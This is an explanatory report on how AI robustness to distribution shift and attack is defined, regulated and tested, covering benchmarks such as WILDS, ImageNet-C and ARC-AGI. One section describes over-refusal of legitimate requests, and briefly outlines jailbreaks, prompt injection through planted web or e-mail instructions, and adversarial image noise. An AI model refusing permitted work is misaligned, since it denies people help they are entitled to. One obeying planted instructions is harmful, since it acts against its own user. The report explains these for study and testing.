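# Robustness of AI systems to unfamiliar situations and malicious use: how it is tested and what the tests show

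## What robustness means and what counts as correct behaviour

Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep behaving correctly when its inputs differ from its training examples. The difference can be accidental, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, or deliberate, as when someone tries to make the system make a mistake or help with a crime. Researchers usually study the accidental cases as natural robustness and the deliberate ones as adversarial robustness, and they test the two differently.

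### What the ordinary test leaves out

Most machine-learning systems learn from examples that pair an input with its correct answer. To check such a system, developers set some examples aside before training and afterwards count how many of them the model gets right. These held-out examples come from the same source as the training data, so a large enough set gives a good estimate of the error rate on further inputs from that source. Statisticians call the pattern of inputs and correct answers in that source the training distribution.

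Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, treat success on held-out data as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, because it gives no guidance about data from a different source. Even for the same source, the score is an average over a limited sample. A fault that affects one input in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing even once in a held-out set of ten thousand.

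To claim more than this, a developer has to state in advance which changes to the inputs the model should withstand and how far its performance may fall. Ben Braiek and Khomh call a model robust if input changes within a stated range do not push its performance below a stated tolerance. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, call the performance part "robustness of what" and the input changes "robustness to what". They show why the second matters by comparing two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One network looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its testers ran six kinds of computed attack at three strengths. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its testers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and then tried it on American ones. Both teams measured how well the network separated diseased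 from healthy images before and after the change. Both could report a result on "robustness", but a buyer could not use either result to judge how a network would handle the other problem.

How much accuracy a model can lose and still count as robust also matters. A common score divides accuracy on changed inputs by accuracy on the originals, so 1 means no loss. A model that falls from 60% to 59% scores 0.98, and one that falls from 95% to 85% scores 0.89, although the second is still right far more often on the changed inputs. The score is therefore useful only alongside the two accuracy figures.

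### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the inputs or correct answers a system meets in use. It has three standard kinds, which a hypothetical phone app can illustrate. The app labels photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its developers trained it on daylight photographs from one forest, where 5% of the mushrooms are poisonous.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs. For example, people might start using the app at dusk, with a flash. The mushrooms are as poisonous as before, but the app has never learned what a poisonous one looks like in that light. If x is the input and y is the right answer, P(x) changes while P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same.

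*Label shift* is a change in how often each answer is the right one. Suppose the app recognises 90% of poisonous mushrooms and 99% of edible ones, and people take it from a forest where 5% of mushrooms are poisonous to one where 40% are. Each kind of mushroom looks the same as before, so P(x | y), the distribution of appearances x for each label y, is unchanged. Only P(y), the share of mushrooms with each label, is different. Accuracy falls only from 98.6% to 95.4%, but the proportion of mushrooms labelled edible that are actually poisonous rises from about one in 190 to about one in 16.

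*Concept shift* is a change in the right answer for a given input, so P(y | x) changes. For example, if doctors discover that a mushroom species people have eaten for generations is toxic, the correct label for the same photograph changes from edible to toxic. Someone has to update the app with this information, because being better at recognising mushrooms would not correct the label.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also counts the arrival of new categories as a shift in concept, as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is given a picture of a fox. The paper uses "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for any mismatch between training and test data. A narrower definition is more helpful for thinking about tests. Under this definition, an input or test set is OOD if the training distribution would rarely or never produce it. The fox is then OOD,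 while a forest with more of the familiar poisonous species is a shift involving only kinds of input that were in the app's training data.

### Average error and worst error

Both accidents and attacks change a system's inputs, but they call for different quantities. Let f be the model and L(f(x), y) its loss, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average error on a new distribution Q is

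A(f, Q) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from Q.

In words, this is the share of wrong answers if the world supplies inputs in the proportions that Q describes. An attacker does not draw inputs from a distribution. He picks them from a set S of everything he is able to present, and the matching quantity is

W(f, S) = max L(f(x), y), over every x in S, where y is the right answer for x.

One failure anywhere in S makes W equal to 1.

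A model can have a very low average error and still perform very badly in the worst case. Suppose it fails on one input in a million. Its average error for ordinary users is 0.0001%, and most of them will never see a mistake. But someone who tries a million random inputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure, and attackers can improve on random search by using the model's responses to see which changes bring them closer to a failure. Once they find one, they can reuse it and share it, so its rarity gives almost no protection against deliberate attacks.

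The reverse inference, from worst-case error to average error, holds if S contains every input that Q produces. The average error then cannot exceed the worst error, so a model with no failures in S has none on Q either. But testers usually have to keep S small to search it or prove anything about it. A road-sign reader that withstands every slight change to pixels can still fail in snow, because a set of slight pixel changes doesn't include snow-covered signs. A good result on one quantity therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

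What belongs in S depends on the threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and of what the attacker can change. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that a face detector needs different tests for an attacker who can alter the pixels of an image and one who can only put on sunglasses. Tamponi and colleagues say that protection against attack is crucial for self-driving cars but may be irrelevant for an epidemiologist's model of how a virus spreads.

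### Correct behaviour when nobody planned for the case

Both formulas assume that the right answer, y, is known, which is not always true. It is known for the mushroom photographed with a flash, because the app should give the same label as in daylight. Testers can mark the app wrong if it does not.

The app has no grounds for calling a species "edible" or "poisonous" if that species appears in no training photograph. The correct behaviour is to abstain, which means declining to answer or handing the case to a person. Tamang and colleagues aim for a model that generalises to familiar things in unfamiliar conditions and rejects things of a kind it has never learned. An app that always declines is useless even though it makes no errors, so testers have to count the answers a system withholds as well as the ones it gets wrong.

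Declining to act can itself be dangerous. A driverless car that stops in the fast lane because it does not recognise an object may kill someone. Its designers want it to fail safely, by moving into whatever state does least harm while it cannot do its job. That state differs from machine to machine, and no training set contains it as a label, so people have to decide on it beforehand.

For language models, correct behaviour also includes refusing some requests. A forager and a poisoner may both ask, in exactly the same words, which deadly mushrooms look most like edible ones. A model should help the forager, who needs the answer to stay alive, but not the poisoner. Refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and a model can score well by doing this if a test counts only harmful answers. The right response to identical requests depends on a judgement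 about who is likely to be asking and how much the answer would help each of them. Data cannot settle that judgement, so developers write policies, and legislators have recently set some of the limits themselves. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans systems built to make intimate images of real people without their consent, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards against that use. The ban does not cover medical images such as mammograms. An image generator that refused all nudity would comply with the ban, but it would also refuse legitimate requests from radiologists.

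### Three sources of malice

The poisoner is a user who wants harmful help. Developers try to stop him with safeguards, which are measures intended to keep a system from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse or filtering its output. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The system then does what the user wants, and the victim is someone else.

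In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the system will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, hoping the system will obey them and act against its user. If the user asked only for a summary, the correct behaviour is to finish the summary and ignore the planted instructions. Refusing the request would be wrong, so a model that is very good at refusing harmful requests from users may still have no defence against prompt injection.

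The third attacker alters an input to make the model give a wrong answer; the altered input is called an adversarial example. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe noise, invisible to people, that makes a model label harmless moles as malignant skin tumours. The system should give the same answer as it would for the unaltered picture. The attack involves no forbidden request and no instructions in the image.

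### Official definitions and the EU's AI Act

Official definitions of robustness are broader and vaguer than these. One comes from a report on neural networks, TR 24029-1, by two standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). According to Tamponi and colleagues, it defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No system could meet that definition if it were taken literally. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a milder definition from another ISO/IEC document in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which says that a system should maintain its performance under "a variety of circumstances". NIST adds that a robust system should keep harm to people low in settings its designers did not expect, so its definition also covers safe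 failure. The framework deals with attacks mainly under a separate heading, security and resilience.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 legally requires "high-risk" AI systems to be robust. These include systems used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and systems that serve as safety parts of regulated products. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* does not define robustness. It requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may use measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. They must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13, on transparency, requires the same instructions to give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against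 which the provider tested the system.

Attacks come under the article's cybersecurity paragraph, which requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and which names adversarial examples. A planted prompt injection seems to fit that wording, but a jailbreak fits less well because the attacker is the user. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) takes the broader view that the robustness duty covers users as well as third parties who try to get round safeguards. The legislators may well have intended this, but it goes beyond the paragraph's wording. The 2026 ban on intimate images is plainer, since it requires providers' safeguards to take account of foreseeable attempts to circumvent them. The recitals mention refusal training and filters among the possible measures.

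Tamponi and colleagues object that Article 15 sets goals without parameters, metrics or thresholds, so a provider cannot tell what it must demonstrate. Suitable tests exist. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the article to stress tests, monitoring for drift in the data, and red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. But an inspector who knows that a provider ran a stress test still does not know what result should have kept the product off the market. The Act covers everything from exam grading to medical devices, and one threshold for all of them would be absurd. Tamponi and colleagues accept this, and want general standards that point to detailed ones for each field, with a shared and regularly updated collection of test methods. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks instead that the rules demand too much of high-risk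 systems.

The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards. A provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced what they called exceptional and temporary measures to speed up the work. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Partly because of the delay, legislators postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 15. The starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Raposo concludes that the postponement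 gave the EU more time but did not address the underlying problem.

The robustness standard is one of the later ones. In May 2025 the committee began a joint text on accuracy and robustness, which appears as Part 2 in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project listing from the German standards institute. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed Part 2 as a text on transparency and included no part on robustness among its main projects. A newer DIN listing shows that a separate Part 5, on robustness alone, started on 4 August 2026. The committee seems to have made robustness a separate project and started again, sixteen months before the first high-risk rules apply. The cybersecurity standard, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), is further along, and its public comment period closed in July. Internationally, ISO/IEC (2025) circulated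 a draft on statistical methods for assessing robustness, which covers only neural networks.

Outsiders have trouble following how the standards are drafted, and Tamponi and colleagues point out that even finished standards are not freely available to the public because of copyright. The EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the complaint about drafting on 27 November 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

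## Tests on data and tasks from outside the training set

To test a model on unfamiliar inputs, testers can collect some, label them with the right answers and count the model's mistakes. Collecting the inputs takes most of the effort. Testers may take scans from a hospital that supplied no training data, photograph the same kinds of object in another country, or train a model on older records and test it on newer ones. Each test estimates the model's average error on one new distribution, written A(f, Q) in the previous section. Since 2019, researchers have studied how well that estimate predicts the error on other distributions. They have also found it increasingly hard to be sure that their test data is new to the model.

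### ImageNetV2 and WILDS

ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories, was the standard test of image recognition for much of the 2010s. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could to create a new test set, ImageNetV2. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs, although nobody had blurred them or tried to trick the models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) explain in *Accuracy on the Line* that small differences from the original procedure were enough to cause a substantial drop.

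WILDS, a collection of datasets that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, tests models on differences between training and test data that arise in real applications. In one task, models name the animal in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the test photographs come from cameras that supplied no training data. In another, models classify satellite images. They train on images from 2002 to 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and their score is their accuracy in the region of the world where they do worst. In a third task, Camelyon17, models decide whether a patch of tissue contains breast cancer, and the test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data.

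It is hard to say how ImageNetV2 differs from the original ImageNet test set. In the WILDS tasks, testers know whether the camera, the year or the hospital changed, so they have a rough idea of why accuracy drops. They still can't isolate a cause, because a new hospital may bring different stains, scanners and patients all at once.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues studied how a model's accuracy on new data relates to its accuracy on familiar data. They trained more than 3,000 models in all, from large neural networks to nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training images. Among models trained on the same dataset, they varied the design, the amount of data and the length of training. They then tested each model on familiar data and on new data, and plotted it as a point with the two accuracies as its coordinates.

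For most of the shifts they tried, the points fell close to a straight line once they had rescaled both axes:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches both ends of the percentage scale. A rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the number of errors, is about eleven times as long on the stretched scale as a rise from 50% to 51%. The constants a and b differ between pairs of datasets. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in rescaled accuracy among 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, and 98.4% among 162 models tested on satellite images.

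Models lose accuracy on the new data, but the loss is predictable. When each model's accuracy on the new data is plotted against its accuracy on the original data, the models fall close to a line. More training data, longer training and better tuning moved models along this line but hardly ever off it. Existing theory had allowed for much wider scatter around it.

Ordinary improvements in accuracy usually carry over to new data, which is useful for developers. But this makes it harder for researchers to show that a special technique improves robustness, because a technique that raises accuracy on new data may just have made the model better overall.

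### Effective robustness

Rohan Taori and colleagues had proposed a way to separate the two in 2020. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on new data minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it as

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_familiar(f)), where β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b).

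Here logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, and it stretches the scale much as Φ⁻¹ does. The function expit turns the result back into a percentage. Testers fit w and b to a group of ordinary models.

Suppose a reviewer tests dozens of apps that identify mushroom species, first on photographs taken in daylight and then on photographs taken at dusk. The line relating the log odds of a correct answer in the two tests has slope w = 1 and intercept b = −0.57. A new app gets 75% right in daylight, which is odds of 3 to 1. Subtracting 0.57 from the log odds multiplies the odds by e^−0.57, or about 0.57, giving 1.7 to 1, so the line predicts 63% at dusk. The app scores 68%, so its effective robustness is 5 percentage points.

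A rival app gets 90% right in daylight, and the line predicts 84% for it at dusk. It scores 80%, so its effective robustness is −4 points. The rival is still the better choice for someone who picks mushrooms at dusk, because the first app scores only 68% then. Effective robustness is meant for researchers, and here it gives them reason to think that something about the first app helps specifically in dim light and might be worth copying.

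### Shifts that break the pattern

On Camelyon17, a model's accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals does not usefully predict its accuracy at a new one. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. Training on strongly altered copies of the images narrowed it a good deal but did not eliminate it. A hospital choosing between two of these systems with identical scores would have to label some of its own slides to find out which one worked there.

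The pattern held only partly for wildlife camera photographs. The line accounted for 88% of the variation among models first trained on ImageNet, but only 54% among models trained solely on the wildlife photographs. Some artificial corruptions, such as random noise in the pixels, also broke the pattern. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model that explains the noise result, but testers cannot be sure beforehand whether a line will hold for a new shift.

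### From one outside test to another

Even a perfect linear relationship would link accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on only one new dataset. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model that does well on one outside test also does well on others. Their task was natural-language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. They used models from the OPT and OLMo 2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They briefly trained each model further on examples from one of two datasets, then tested it on the study's seven other datasets.

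The largest OPT model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 86.0% on one outside test, MNLI, and 49.7% on another, PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. PAWS pairs sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, so a model that relies on matching words will do poorly. The largest OLMo 2 model scored 84.1% on MNLI and 69.6% on PAWS. It led OPT by 20 points on PAWS but trailed by 16 on SciTail, which draws on school science questions, so a tester using only one of these tests could choose either model depending on the test.

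Models that are better at a task tend to do better on every test of it, and Boglioni and colleagues wanted to remove that effect. They tested each model repeatedly during the extra training. For each outside dataset d they fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on d from accuracy on the familiar dataset at the same moment, and kept the difference e between the actual and the predicted accuracy. The partial correlation of two outside datasets is then

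ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(e for d₁, e for d₂).

A positive correlation means that when a model does better than expected on one dataset, it also tends to do so on the other. The correlations followed no stable pattern. The same two datasets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones.

Some of this instability is probably noise. The OPT models score around 50% on PAWS throughout, so the remaining differences there are largely due to chance, which can produce correlations of either sign. The models are also small by 2026 standards, the study covers a single task, and most of the checks for test material in the training data were inconclusive. But the gap between 86.0% and 49.7% does not depend on the correlation analysis, and it is enough to show that passing one outside test is weak evidence that a model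 will pass another.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

If test results don't transfer to new data, everyone who deploys a model needs to test it on their own data, which is expensive to label. A hospital has plenty of slides, for example, but it has to pay pathologists to mark the tumours. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs.

One method predicts a model's accuracy on new data from its confidence in its answers. Using familiar, labelled data, testers set a confidence threshold so that the share of inputs above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new inputs above the same threshold is then the predicted accuracy on the new data. Another method measures how often several models agree with each other, because in many cases their agreement on new data is linearly related to their agreement on familiar data.

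In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if its ranking of the models correlated above 0.7 with their ranking by true accuracy. Nine of the ten methods were effective on a standard set of artificially corrupted images, two were effective on Camelyon17, and none were effective on the images from the wildlife cameras. The agreement method had a correlation of −0.64 on Camelyon17, so a hospital that relied on it would have tended to pick the worse models.

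The methods did especially badly where models were confidently wrong. In one dataset of celebrity faces, most of the blond people in the training photographs are women, and models learn to label blond men as not blond, with high confidence. No method was effective for blond men, and only one was effective for women with an illness visible in a chest X-ray. A warning would be most useful in these cases, because the model has learned a misleading shortcut and reports high confidence in its wrong answers.

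Most of the methods also produce only a score for ranking models, so a hospital could use them to choose the best of thirty models but not to tell whether that model is good enough.

### Making tests comparable

Research teams usually choose their own datasets and tuning, which makes their results hard to compare. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for systems that combine signals such as video and sound. It compares ordinary training with eight specialised methods for coping with new settings, all under the same rules, using 7,402 networks trained on 95 tasks.

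The best specialised method scored 66.6% at judging whether a speaker's sentiment was positive or negative, compared with 65.6% for ordinary training. The gain was larger for diagnosing faults in motors, where the best method raised accuracy from 69.9% to 78.2%. Dong and colleagues describe the gains overall as marginal, which understates the motor result. But networks that had trained on the target motors' operating conditions reached 99.9%, so most of the loss from the shift remained. The method that was best at recognising kitchen activities from video and sound came last at diagnosing motor faults.

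Driving researchers have tried to standardise how test data differ from training data. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) uses about 45,000 traffic scenes recorded for the driverless-car company Waymo, and models have to predict where the vehicles will go next. The software describes each scene by one chosen property, such as its road layout or its risk to the car, and sets aside an extreme 15% or so for testing. With a random split instead, errors on the test scenes were less than 1% higher on average. With the riskiest scenes set aside, predicted paths ran into other road users 26% more often. Setting aside unusual road layouts increased the error in a vehicle's predicted final position by 13%.

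Each model gets a quality score, which compares it with a simple model that ignores the map and the other traffic, and a stability score, which compares it with its own results on the random split. The two rankings were nearly opposite. A model called AutoBot was the least stable, and its collision rate rose by 45% on the riskiest scenes, from 2.2% to 3.2%. But a passenger would care more about the rate itself than the increase, and AutoBot's rate was still only about half the 6.6% of Wayformer, the model with the highest quality score.

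Splitting existing data takes little work and lets researchers test many properties on the same recordings, but it cannot produce scenes that no car has recorded. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per split, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

### The dispute over CLIP

All of these tests depend on knowing what the training data contained. This was easy when most researchers trained on ImageNet, but it became difficult with CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the category name that fits it best, and it doesn't need to be trained on ImageNet's photographs to do so.

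CLIP scored 63% on ImageNet's ordinary test, which uses photographs, and 42% on ImageNet-Sketch, which uses drawings of the same categories. Models trained on ImageNet do far worse on the drawings. Their trend line predicts a score of about 14% on the drawings for a model that scores 68% on the photographs, according to *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023). CLIP was more than 25 points above that line, and many researchers concluded that it could handle unfamiliar images in a way that earlier models could not.

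Shi and colleagues objected to using ImageNet as the familiar test for every model. CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet, so it scores lower there than on images like its own training data, and the line predicts too low a score for it on unfamiliar data. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on web images. The web-trained models looked more robust than the ImageNet models when ImageNet was the familiar test, but less robust when the familiar test was a set of web images.

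To treat both groups fairly, they predicted accuracy on new data from both familiar tests at once, which replaces the line with a plane:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

For models trained on LAION, a large public collection of web images and captions, average effective robustness fell from 6.0 points to zero. But some larger LAION models that Shi and colleagues downloaded stayed 7.5 points above the plane on a test of paintings, cartoons and toys, down from almost 40 points above the line. The method also requires testers to know what data each model was trained on, which companies seldom disclose.

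Another possible explanation was that CLIP had trained on copies of the test drawings. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues checked this with a version of LAION with about 200 million images. For each test drawing, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet and deleted every LAION image that resembled the drawing more closely, removing 8.3 million images in total. When they trained CLIP again on the rest, its accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above 14%. They concluded that close matches were not the main explanation. They also noted that deleting a sketch of a dog would still leave sketches of other animals in the training data.

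In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, including some of the researchers from the 2023 study, removed the remaining "renditions" (drawings, paintings and graphics) as well. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural pictures or renditions and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Using the classifier, they found that the 2023 deletions had left in at least 11 million renditions. They then trained new CLIP models on different mixtures of 57 million images each and tested them on sets from which they had removed misplaced images.

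| Training images | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural pictures, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to be similar for larger sets, though they did not train on any.

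They present this as a direct challenge to the 2023 study, but the two results are compatible. Drawings in the training data contributed a lot to CLIP's success, even though close matches to the test drawings contributed little. People who need to sort drawings can still rely on CLIP's accuracy with them, but it was a mistake to treat that accuracy as evidence about kinds of image that are rare on the web, such as thermal camera pictures.

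### Contamination in tests of language models

Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in the training data. Language models train on so much of the web that their training data may include any public test, along with its answers. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the best-known test of programming ability, consisted of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A solution counted as correct if it passed a set of automatic checks. Epoch AI (September 2026) recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Contamination makes scores too high and faulty checks make them too low, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct an old score.

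Measuring how much a model has memorised is hard when its developer does not publish the training data. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) altered the prompts of 19 programming benchmarks in small, increasing steps and recorded the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps. They reasoned that a model reciting from memory will fail abruptly when the prompt changes. Defects4J, a collection of software bugs that researchers often suspect is in models' training data, was less sensitive to these changes (0.2 to 0.4) than the other bug-repair benchmarks (0.5 to 0.8).

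This doesn't rule out memorisation of Defects4J, because a model might have memorised a famous bug so thoroughly that it recognises the bug even after a few characters are changed. A large drop doesn't prove memorisation either, since Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that it can also come from a gap in the model's knowledge. The CLIP experiments also suggest that a model may have trained on thousands of exercises of the same type as the test without training on the test itself, which a search for copies would not detect.

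### Private test sets

The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of reasoning, does this with ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which a model has to work out a rule from a few examples. Commercial models such as GPT and Claude run on their developers' computers, so anyone who tests them has to send the questions there. ARC Prize uses a "semi-private" set for these models and keeps a fully private one for programs that run offline in its competitions, so the best-protected questions measure those programs and not the commercial models that most people use. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best program in the 2026 competition solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the winner a year earlier.

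Keeping a test set private helps keep its questions out of the training data, but a model can still train on similar questions, which is what mattered most for CLIP. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions. And if developers can submit many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score, they gradually fit it to the test without seeing the questions.

### Questions about future events

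Forecasting contests use questions about events that have not happened yet, such as elections, so no training set contains the answers. AI systems have recently become very good at these contests. AFP (October 2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AIs took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. Metaculus, the forecasting site behind the contest, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson (December 2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that on questions from May to August 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

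These results cannot come from memorised answers, so they are some of the cleanest evidence of success on new questions. But new questions can still be about familiar kinds of events. Central banks, for example, set interest rates several times a year, and a model can learn from decades of these decisions how often they do what the markets expect. Few events in any one summer are unlike anything in the historical record, so the contests provide little evidence of how the bots would handle an event without precedent.

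Another limitation is that testers have to wait for the events to happen, which rules out questions about the distant future. By the time the outcomes are known, the developer may have replaced the model. Testers can't rerun the contest with the new model, because its training data may include those outcomes.

### Newly invented tasks

Testers can also invent a task that did not exist when the model was trained. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small interactive games, divided into public, semi-private and private sets, according to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

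A model receives no instructions, so it must learn by acting what its moves do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives the first results, which were close to zero: 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By July the record was 7.8%, according to the news site The Decoder. Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November. The best models can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar game about as well as this test can measure.

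The scores depend heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 improved when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that provides similar functions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all users but not software built for the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal. Buyers will get more relevant results if they test a model with the same software and settings that it will have in use.

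ARC Prize lists these scores for models from October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |

Inkling 2 Small solves four-fifths of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but almost none of the games. Differences in settings may explain part of the gap, but even triple its score on the games would be below 8%. As with the language-inference tests, success on one set of unfamiliar problems did not carry over to another, even though the same foundation designed both.

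An invented task is also new only until its release. Developers then know what sort of game to expect and can build thousands of similar ones for training without obtaining the secret ones. A score of 100% in November could reflect a general ability to handle unfamiliar situations, practice on games of this type, or some of each, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. The games are also much tidier than most settings where people use AI. Each has fixed rules and a goal that a player can reach, and a wrong move harms nobody, so a model can learn by trying things out. A model that reads tissue slides at a new hospital can't experiment on the patients, and it often gets no feedback on which of its answers were wrong.

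## Controlled changes and repeated trials

When testers can't tell why a model loses accuracy at a new hospital, they can learn more by keeping the task fixed, changing one thing, and comparing the model's answers before and after. Researchers call such a change a perturbation when they know how it affects the right answer.

To test the mushroom app in poor light, for example, its developers could darken 1,000 daylight photographs by the same amount. They can reuse the original labels and see which answers change. If accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, the app may have lost 50 right answers and gained none, or lost 120 and gained 70. The app is much less steady in the second case, although the accuracy figures are the same.

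### Corrupted images and altered sums

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published the best-known test of this kind, ImageNet-C, in 2019. It applies 19 types of artificial corruption to ImageNet photographs, in four groups: noise, blur, weather such as fog and frost, and digital faults such as heavy compression. Each type comes in five strengths, so testers can see how quickly accuracy falls as the picture gets worse. Developers can also train on the corruptions, so *BIRD* (2025), which presents a method for passing robustness from one model to another, used 15 types in training and kept the other four for the test.

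Models trained on web images do well on ImageNet-C, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that the training data already included many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, just as CLIP's included drawings. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of small pictures. The scores of nine web-trained models varied far more on these than on older tests, with a standard deviation of about 27 points instead of 10. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 volunteers, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds.

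Most of ImageNet-C is no longer difficult. *SwordBench* (2026) found that only two of the ImageNet-C corruptions, both random noise, consistently lowered accuracy across the models it tested. The paper left out the highest corruption strength because it often hides the object, and a wrong answer then does not show a fault in the model.

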